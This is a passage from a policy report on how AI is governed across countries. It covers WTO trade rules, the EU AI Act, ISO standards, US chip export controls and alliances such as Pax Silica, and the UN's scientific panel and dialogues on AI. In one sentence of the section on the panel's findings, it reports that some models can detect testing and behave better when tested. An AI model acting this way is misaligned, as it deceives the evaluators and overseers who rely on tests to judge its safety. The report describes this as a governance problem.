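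Under Article 12.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, other members should not expect developing countries to base their regulations on international standards that do not suit their development, financial or trade needs. Kenya could therefore write an AI rule for its own market that is simpler than an ISO standard. A Kenyan company that wants to sell in Europe would still have to satisfy European law.

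How much of this applies to frontier models is uncertain. The agreement covers goods, and a medical device containing AI is clearly a good, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, for which the WTO has separate, looser rules. Enforcement has also weakened. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government can stall a case by appealing. The EU, China, Brazil and others have agreed on a substitute among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

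Governments raise objections in a WTO committee, and most never become lawsuits. The regulating country has to listen and usually replies. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the committee in November 2021, and China raised concerns about it there. Other members cannot use the committee to force the EU to change a law, but a well-prepared objection can sometimes win a clarification or a longer transition period.

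### Who has a say

Only EU members vote on EU law. Most laws need a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Five members (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania) are outside the OECD, but they have about 7% of the population and cannot block such a law by themselves.

Other countries can copy the Act. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that also sorts AI systems by risk. A national law would give Brazil its own regulator and the right to demand information, although developers have less to lose in Brazil than in the EU. When a country copies the Act, the EU also still makes the original choices, such as the threshold.

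A country that does nothing may also benefit, because developers tend to train one model for the whole world, and tests they run for the AI Office may improve the version they sell in Nigeria. But the Commission keeps what it learns confidential, so Nigeria has no right to read the safety reports. The Commission's questions in November also focused on incidents in Europe.

Lobbying favours those who already have influence. In 2025 the US mission to the EU urged the Commission, unsuccessfully, to drop the draft Code of Practice. Few developing countries have enough digital specialists in Brussels to follow the drafts, and the public consultation on the Commission's guidelines lasted only a month. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU has also been considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. Other governments could at least negotiate the terms of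 such a deal.

ISO's membership looks far more equal. Developing countries make up roughly three-quarters of its more than 170 members, though some lack full voting rights. But only about 40 national bodies are participating members of SC 42, which works on AI standards. Standards bodies from six countries (China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) run around two-thirds of all ISO committee secretariats, which organise the drafting and circulate the texts. The American body runs the secretariat for SC 42.

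The cost of taking part explains much of the gap. Drafting happens in several working groups at once, and most experts need an employer to pay for their time and travel. A large technology company can send someone to every group, while a national body with one AI specialist has to choose. ISO offers training and some travel support, but a country that could not follow the drafting gets less from its vote at the end. China, India and Singapore have the engineers to take part throughout, so participation depends more on money and expertise than on OECD membership.

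### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** The AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. ISO, IEC and ITU standards on AI bind no one until a law or contract refers to them.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** Yes, including American and Chinese ones, if they sell in the EU. Whether it covers a model still in testing is disputed.
3. **What happens on a breach?** The Commission can fine the company or have the model taken off the EU market. By November 2026 it had only asked questions.
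4. **How long did it take?** The duties applied four years and three months after the proposal, and the power to fine came a year later. An ISO standard often takes about three years, and then has to wait for a law or a buyer to use it.
5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** Malta and Cyprus vote on EU law, while China and Chad can only comment or object. In ISO any full member can vote, and a group of them can block a standard, but China can also afford to help write it. In the ITU even Chad can formally oppose a sensitive standard.

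## Chip export controls and supply alliances: who decides access to compute

The United States can keep the best AI chips out of many other countries through export controls, national laws that require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and which buyers may receive them. No treaty governs those decisions, and the buyer's government has no vote on them.

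### How an American licence binds a buyer elsewhere

The controls work because very few companies can make the parts. Nvidia and other American firms design most AI chips, using mainly American design software. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese firms supply other machines and specialised chemicals. China's Huawei also sells AI chips, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using them "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

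American controls apply to more than goods shipped from the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that they also cover foreign products with more than a small share of American content, usually 25%. Under "foreign direct product" rules, they can cover a product with no American content if, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes, the maker relied on an American design, American software or equipment designed in America.

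Suppose a firm in Jakarta orders Nvidia servers from an assembler in Malaysia. Since November 2026, such an order has needed an American licence, even if the processors come from Taiwan, the memory comes from South Korea, and nothing passes through the United States.

The Jakarta firm never agreed to obey BIS. But a seller that ships without a licence risks fines, prosecution and losing its own access to American technology, so it will insist on a licence. The licence can restrict who uses the chips and where they may go next. As with FATF's lists, private companies do much of the enforcement because they fear American regulators.

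### From China controls to a quota for most of the world

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the limits and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through intermediaries. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among them. BIS would normally approve applications for these four and refuse those for China. It also required a licence for sales to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was based. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI processors need.

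The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, sorting countries into three tiers, which are described in Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). The top tier, made up of 17 OECD countries and Taiwan, could buy chips largely without restriction. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed shut out, as did Macau. The remaining states, roughly 150, received a quota. They included nearly all developing countries and 20 OECD members, such as Poland and Mexico.

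The basic quota was the equivalent of 50,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip) per country, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same quota as Malta, with about half a million, and neither had negotiated it. A government could double its quota by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, so only the buyer's own policy was open to bargaining. The public could comment until 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule.

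The quota would hardly have mattered for the poorest countries. At about $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would have cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity, and small orders, such as those from universities, needed no licence. The quota was a bigger problem for countries that hoped to host large data centres, such as India, Malaysia and Brazil. Operators that met strict security conditions could apply for a separate allowance, but BIS set those conditions too.

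Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" in a blog post quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS cited the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of second-tier countries. Those countries had no formal way to appeal the quota, but their displeasure evidently had some influence on the decision.

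In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls on China itself. It began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include customer screening and a limit on shipments to China and Macau, set at 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States.

### The rules in force since November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a new rule, which took effect three days later. It formally abolished the country tiers and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list of destinations for which exporters need a licence. BIS said it added the five because chips sent there were unusually likely to end up with prohibited users. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries now on the list. The table shows how the rules have treated an ordinary local buyer of advanced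 AI chips in seven countries.

| Buyer's country | From November 2023 | Diffusion rule, never enforced | From November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No licence | No quota | No licence |
| India | No licence | Quota | No licence |
| Kenya | No licence | Quota | No licence |
| Singapore | No licence | Quota | Licence, case by case |
| Kazakhstan | Licence, normally approved | Quota | Licence |
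| United Arab Emirates | Licence, normally approved | Quota | Licence, normally approved; none for pre-approved users |
| China | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused | Licence; some chips case by case |

A second part of the rule applies to data centres everywhere, including in Japan and Kenya. Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad from data centres with chips they could not buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. If the data centre's operator will not or cannot identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

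BIS measures this amount in "total processing performance" (TPP), which for one chip is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000. The limit of 12 million therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 such chips would take almost 13 months to perform the $10^{25}$ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk:

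$$\frac{10^{25}}{750 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}.$$

The 50,000 chips of the old national quota would have needed about six days.

The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago. The owner needs a licence from BIS if it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get one. It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to require this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress never passed.

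The five newly listed countries could respond only after the decision. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reported that Indonesia's government was reviewing the measure and was open to "technical dialogue". Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on companies there, and that the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements. These talks may make licences easier to get, especially since BIS considers how well a country runs its own export controls and cooperates on enforcement. These criteria also mean BIS can influence another country's laws without a treaty.

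A licence gives a government less certainty than a quota about how many chips it can get. Under the diffusion rule, Indonesia would at least have known how many it could plan for, whereas BIS can now refuse each shipment separately. BIS can also add more countries to the list.

### Why allies coordinate outside Wassenaar

The United States could not on its own have kept chip-making equipment from China, because ASML and the main Japanese suppliers need permission from their own governments too. The usual forum for coordinating such controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996. Its members agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists are not legally binding. Each member puts them into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

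India became the 42nd member in 2017. Nine of the 42 are outside the OECD: Argentina, Bulgaria, Croatia, India, Malta, Romania, Russia, South Africa and Ukraine. China, Taiwan, Singapore and Brazil are not members. The group decides by consensus on the lists and on new members, so each of the nine formally has the same power to block a change as the United States.

Russia has that power too. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members have found it hard to agree on new controls with Russia in the group. The group's annual cycle was also slow for a fast-moving industry, and its founders never meant it to single out one country, as the chip controls do.

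The main suppliers therefore negotiated privately and each changed its own law. Japan restricted 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed with controls on more of ASML's machines in September. *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023) describes the American changes that October as an apparent attempt to match them. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on quantum computers and some chip-making tools, and waived its licence requirement for countries that adopted equivalent rules. This route is faster than Wassenaar, but it has no membership list or voting rule, and the suppliers have no reason to invite a country that has no relevant technology to control.

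### What Pax Silica offers its members

The United States launched a more visible group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Its first signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The non-OECD members then included Singapore, India, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. A separate "AI Opportunity Statement", about expanding access to AI, had 35 signatories.

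Members of Pax Silica promise to cooperate on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres, and to become less dependent on suppliers that could put pressure on them. The text is a declaration of intent and not a treaty, as Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* notes. Its stated aims concern supply and investment, and none requires a developer to test a model.

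Some observers expect more from Pax Silica than its text promises. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions a view of it as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. So far it has not given members equal access to compute. Singapore was a founding member, but BIS put it on the licence list eleven months later. The United Arab Emirates joined later but has far better terms, which BIS granted by changing its own rules in July 2026. Membership may help a government make its case in Washington, which still makes the licensing decisions.

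### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026. Three weeks later, on 16 July, the same minister signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. By late October Kazakhstan was still the only country in both, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

Kazakhstan had practical reasons to join each. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because the government was waiting for an American export licence. An American developer, Firebird, is building a data-centre complex at Ekibastuz, where the government plans to have 100,000 GPUs and $10 billion of investment. That number of GPUs is twice the national quota under the diffusion rule, even before allowing for the greater speed of newer chips, although an American developer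 might have qualified for a separate allowance.

China is also a major investor, and its organisation, WAICO, offers a chance to help shape international AI standards, which Pax Silica does not. Kazakhstan hopes to take that chance and has offered to host WAICO's first meeting, The Astana Times reported in *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). "We don't want this binary choice," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova said in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

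Washington may try to make countries choose between the Pax Silica declaration and other initiatives. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The wording that The Jerusalem Post published describes signing the declaration as a commitment that a country cannot combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives". The draft does not name China. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it might still change it.

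Kazakhstan has broken no rule. Anna Sytnik notes in Kommersant that the Chinese-led organisation does not forbid dual membership, and that the American warning is a draft political demand with no established procedure for expelling anyone. Expulsion from Pax Silica would not by itself cancel an export licence. But the US government both runs the coalition and issues the licences, so Kazakhstan has good reason to take even a draft seriously.

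The licence list includes countries from both camps. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Chinese-led agreement, while Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, and BIS added all three to the list on the same day. This suggests that BIS was mainly concerned about diverted chips, not about punishing countries for their diplomacy.

### Security, profit and the countries in between

The American security case is that advanced computing can help a rival's armed forces, hackers and intelligence services, and that nobody can reliably separate military from civilian use once the chips have arrived. Diversion is a real problem, and Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. However, sales figures overstate the problem. Nvidia books about 22% of its revenue in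 Singapore, where only 1% of the chips are used, but Wong explained that most of those chips go straight from the factory to other countries.

IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reported that China's foreign ministry condemned the November rule as economic coercion and accused Washington of interfering in normal trade. Beijing restricts exports of its own rare earths, so it does not object to export controls in general. Its criticism of US motives is more persuasive. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) concluded that the changes that year were mainly meant to preserve American leadership in AI. The January 2026 conditions also protect American customers' supply of chips, which has little to do with the danger of selling them to China. The US government has pursued both military and commercial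 advantage, which overlap here.

Developing countries have a different complaint. BIS exempts companies with an American parent from the new licence requirement for the five countries, provided that suppliers file monthly reports. A Brazilian university that wants its own chips therefore needs a licence, while an American cloud company operating in Brazil does not. Hendrichs expects the rule to hit data-centre operators with Chinese-owned customers hardest, but also to affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips. He expects less effect on firms that rent from an American cloud provider. The rule therefore encourages the dependence on American providers that many of these governments were trying to escape. Countries that pooled chips in Brazil or Indonesia would face the same problem.

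### Whether chip controls could make AI safer

Controls meant to preserve a lead can slow a rival's frontier developers, but they don't make anyone's models safer. The November rule depends on the customer's nationality and how much computing power the customer rents. A supplier would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese retailer that used them to write product descriptions. An American company could use 100,000 chips at home to train a model capable of serious cyberattacks, and these rules would not require it to test the model. The diffusion rule was slightly closer to a safety measure because it also controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to run a copy. The November rule removed that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

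The same licensing system could still support a safety standard. Data centres abroad must now find out who owns their customers, and a licence could also require them to report any very large training run, so that a regulator would at least know which developer to question. The United States briefly had such a duty at home under an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

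The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed that exported AI chips be able to confirm their location. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip must be within roughly 200 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. A chip in Shenzhen therefore could not pass for one in Singapore unless someone had extracted its key.

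Such a check could help an inspector confirm that a declared data centre holds the chips its owner reported, which any agreement to limit large training runs would require. It does not show what the chips are computing. American officials have so far relied partly on visits. They checked Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in June 2025. The company later came under scrutiny for allegedly sending Nvidia chips to China, which it denies.

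Whether other governments accept chip location reporting depends heavily on who receives the data. If the reports go only to Washington, they will reasonably treat them as intelligence gathering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, which the company denied. Reporting would be easier to accept if a joint body held the data and American data centres had to report on the same terms, but the United States has little reason to offer that while it can impose checks on others without accepting them itself.

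### The five questions

1. **Who is bound?** Companies that make, sell or hold the controlled chips, in almost any country. Wassenaar and Pax Silica bind nobody.
2. **Does the rule reach frontier developers?** It limits the computing power of Chinese developers, but puts no safety duty on any developer.
3. **What happens on a breach?** A company can face fines, prosecution and the loss of American technology. BIS has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.
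4. **How long did it take?** Three days from release to effect in November 2026. The diffusion rule died four months after publication without ever being enforced.
5. **What can non-OECD states decide?** Nothing in BIS. India and Russia can block changes to Wassenaar's lists, but the main suppliers no longer depend on them. China can retaliate, Singapore and the Gulf states can bargain, and Chad can do neither.

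## The UN General Assembly: a seat for every state, without power to bind

Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Indonesia and Malaysia have the same vote there as the United States or China, whereas they had none on the American rule that required licences for their chip imports. The Assembly cannot make governments or companies obey rules about AI, but since 2024 it has agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference on how to govern it.

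### What an Assembly resolution can do

The UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost any international problem and make recommendations to its members. The most important questions need a two-thirds majority of the states voting for or against, which is 129 if all 193 members vote. Other questions need a simple majority. The African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups have 141 votes, so together they could pass a resolution on frontier AI even if the United States and every European government objected. The resolution would not be legally binding, even on the governments that voted for it.

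The Assembly's decisions on the UN's own affairs do bind members. It sets the UN's budget, decides what share each state pays and appoints many officials. A state that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote. Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had recently paid enough to get below that limit, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. On other matters, only the Security Council can give orders that every member must carry out.

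A resolution can still lead to law indirectly. The Assembly can start negotiations on a treaty, as it did on tax, and adopt the finished text, though states must then ratify it. Resolutions can also serve as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that a long series of Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish a legal ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. If the main AI powers opposed a resolution on frontier models, it would probably fail to establish customary law for the same reason.

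### What the UN's AI texts ask of governments

Four texts contain most of what UN members have jointly recommended on civilian AI. The Assembly adopted three of them, and the oldest comes from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, where each member also has one vote.

| Text | Date | Main requests to states |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | November 2021 | Assess the ethical impact of AI systems, keep people responsible for decisions, and do not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
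| Resolution 78/265, proposed by the United States | March 2024 | Develop national rules, encourage testing before deployment, and stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| Resolution 78/311, proposed by China | July 2024 | Help developing countries with skills, technology and infrastructure, and keep business conditions open and non-discriminatory |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, build capacity in developing countries, and promote transparency and human oversight |

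UNESCO's recommendation requires slightly more follow-up than the others. Under UNESCO's constitution, members must submit a recommendation to their national authorities within a year and report on what they have done. They have to consider the text but may decide to do nothing. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

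The United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions in 2024, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither resolution contains a compute threshold or a way to check whether states comply. The wording did little to constrain its supporters, and five months after the Assembly called for non-discriminatory business conditions, the United States extended its chip controls on China to fast memory.

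In the United Nations' *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*, Secretary-General António Guterres calls the Global Digital Compact "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI". The Compact is an annex to an Assembly resolution, so it is a political promise without legal force. It led to the panel and the dialogue, and it asks the Secretary-General to find voluntary ways to fund AI capacity in developing countries.

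### Choosing forty scientists

Governments took another eleven months to agree how the two bodies would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, and the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". He also made clear that it had not given up its main demands for capacity-building and a meaningful part in AI processes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

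The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for choosing the panel. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

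Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 seats. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Nineteen members are from outside the OECD. Africa has 8 members, Asia and the Pacific 10, Latin America and the Caribbean 4, and Eastern Europe 3. The remaining 15 come from the Western group, which has 29 of the UN's 193 states and includes the United States.

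Nationality gives only a rough idea of whose experience the panel reflects. Hoda Heidari of Iran, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Rita Orji of Nigeria all work at North American universities. They may know their home countries well, but their institutions have computing resources and research networks that few universities in Dakar or Lagos can match.

On 12 February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the whole list of panel members. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported that Russia, China and US allies in Europe and Asia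 voted in favour. Ukraine supported the panel itself but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

The United States objected to the appointments but lost the General Assembly vote heavily, and two Americans took their seats on the panel. The objection might have stopped the appointments in a body that worked by consensus. Losing the vote did not oblige the United States to use the panel's work.

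The panel has a narrow mandate to analyse existing research on non-military uses of AI. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add shorter briefs. The resolution gives it no right to question a developer or test an unreleased model, whereas the European Commission can demand a company's documents. The panel also has little secure funding, because it depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

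### What the panel found

The panel released its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. Its central finding on governance is that outsiders know too little. The companies that build frontier models largely design their own safety evaluations, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Some developers hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves and no outside body verifies it. The panel concluded that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

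Testing has also become harder. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves better then could mislead even an independent evaluator. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma: if they wait for firm evidence of a danger, they may be too late to prevent it. The panel inventoried corporate, national and international governance instruments and found only limited evidence on whether they work.

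Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel divides AI capacity into infrastructure, skilled people and public institutions' ability to understand and regulate the technology. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to figures it cites from the UN's trade and development body. Model production is even more uneven. Of the 107 notable models the panel counts for 2025, American institutions produced 59 and Chinese ones 35.

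A country that relies entirely on imported models may therefore gain access to AI while losing control over its safeguards. The safety institutes' joint tests had already found weaker safeguards outside English. In its report for the United Nations, the panel adds that safeguards may not fit local habits, citing an East African scam that uses mobile money. It suggests that creating new safety institutes and seconding technical experts to regulators could help, and that countries may have to pool chips, data and talent.

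These suggestions come close to policy advice. Mila, the Quebec research institute that co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded, says he and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, made no recommendations so that the work would not become politicised. The members broadly agree with the report, but none has to endorse every point.

The panel's report overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report, which it cites and which Bengio also chairs. The main advantage of the panel's report is political, because a government in Africa or Asia cannot easily dismiss it as the work of a rich countries' club. The panel has no better access than any other researcher to the secretive parts of frontier development, and while it can say that companies disclose too little, it has no power to make them disclose more.

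### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments first discussed the panel's findings together at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, researchers, technical experts and civil society groups also took part, according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Speakers included a Google vice-president, Estonian President Alar Karis and the head of Smart Africa, an alliance promoting digital development.

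Guterres set out four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. In his speech, published by the United Nations, he argued that "safety travels with the technology" if countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility. Nobody had to accept his priorities, and the Dialogue placed no duties on developers. Resolution 79/325 created it as a place to discuss cooperation and share experience, with a summary by the co-chairs as its formal product. States and UN agencies also launched a coalition on children's rights and AI at the meeting, which 5Rights welcomed in *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*.

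Participants from developing countries raised practical problems that richer governments can overlook. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, said that the lack of capacity to oversee AI was one of the least discussed divides. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Linda Bonyo, head of a Nairobi digital law organisation, objected that too many of these discussions take place in Geneva. A ministry with two AI specialists may not be able to spare one for a week in Switzerland, and travel support depends on voluntary donations.

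Guterres later said that 111 of the countries participating in the Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That cannot be literally true, because every UN member could join the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. The figure also fits poorly with the New Delhi Declaration, which 90 states had endorsed in February. Stokel-Walker put attendance at Geneva at 163 countries, which would leave only 52 with earlier experience. Even if the roughly 30 absent UN members had all endorsed the declaration, about 60 endorsers would have attended, so Guterres's 111 would still include some of them.

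He was probably using a narrower count that left out UN texts, like the one by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The figure is still a rough sign that the Dialogue reached many governments that the clubs had not, but it does not show how many of them spoke or brought a technical expert.

The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could have more influence. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, so states will have to negotiate shared wording, which they did not have to do in Geneva. Any agreement will be non-binding, but it will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Members may also decide at that session whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

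### What came out of Bridgetown

Before that meeting, on 23 November 2026, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the UN expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The Berliner Zeitung put the number at more than 250.

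The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The framework would cover safety measures, testing, transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and would help countries put these into practice. According to the Berliner Zeitung, governments would also report serious incidents across borders.

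The summit adopted no treaty, and its organisers had not planned to negotiate one. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of the proposed framework beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He said countries could build their own safety institutions on it. According to WAM (2026), Guterres also ruled out a single model for everyone and spoke of making national approaches compatible through common terms and comparable assessments.

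To explain why this help is necessary, Gill cited the World Development Report 2026, saying that high-income countries have 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six. Such a team helps a hospital or bank contain a cyberattack and restore its systems. There are around 25 low-income countries, so most probably have none. A shared reporting rule would do little for a country with no team to receive the warning.

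To narrow the gap, Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The Berliner Zeitung reports a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' declaration names no donors. That sum could buy 100,000 advanced chips at about $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. Kazakhstan alone plans to install that many at one complex. The money would go much further on training evaluators and response teams.

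Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies create shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. A pool would suit countries that need a large cluster only occasionally, for instance to adapt a model to a local language or run safety tests. Members would have to agree on who hosts the machines and who uses them first, and the host might need an American export licence. The pools are still only a proposal, but the UN already supports a network of 27 training and research centres in five regions that could help run them.

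Mottley said that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. Barbados could put such a clause into its own contracts without waiting for the UN, but it is a small customer and a supplier could refuse. Governments that buy together would have a better chance of getting it accepted.

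### Whether a universal seat has changed any rule

The General Assembly's work on AI has not visibly changed any rule that frontier developers follow. Those rules come from laws such as the EU's AI Act, American export controls and the developers' own safety policies. The Assembly's resolutions are requests to governments, and developers have no legal duty to follow them.

The UN's defenders reply that shared evidence and a common agenda have to come before binding rules. Guterres made this argument when he launched the panel's report, and warned that governments and the public would lose influence over AI the longer they went without common rules (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). A government that has never discussed incident reporting is unlikely to ratify a treaty about it.

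Climate policy partly supports this reply. The Assembly endorsed a new scientific panel, the IPCC, in December 1988 and opened treaty negotiations two years later. States signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. Human rights treaties took longer. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, but the two main treaties based on it did not enter into force until 1976.

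But evidence and agenda-setting can also lead to a treaty that the states it most needs to bind don't join. In 2017, after the Assembly had called for negotiations, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 2021, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined. A UN convention on AI, an idea that Singapore has raised, could end up the same way if the United States and China stayed out. The largest emitters did join the climate convention, partly because it set no binding limits on their emissions.

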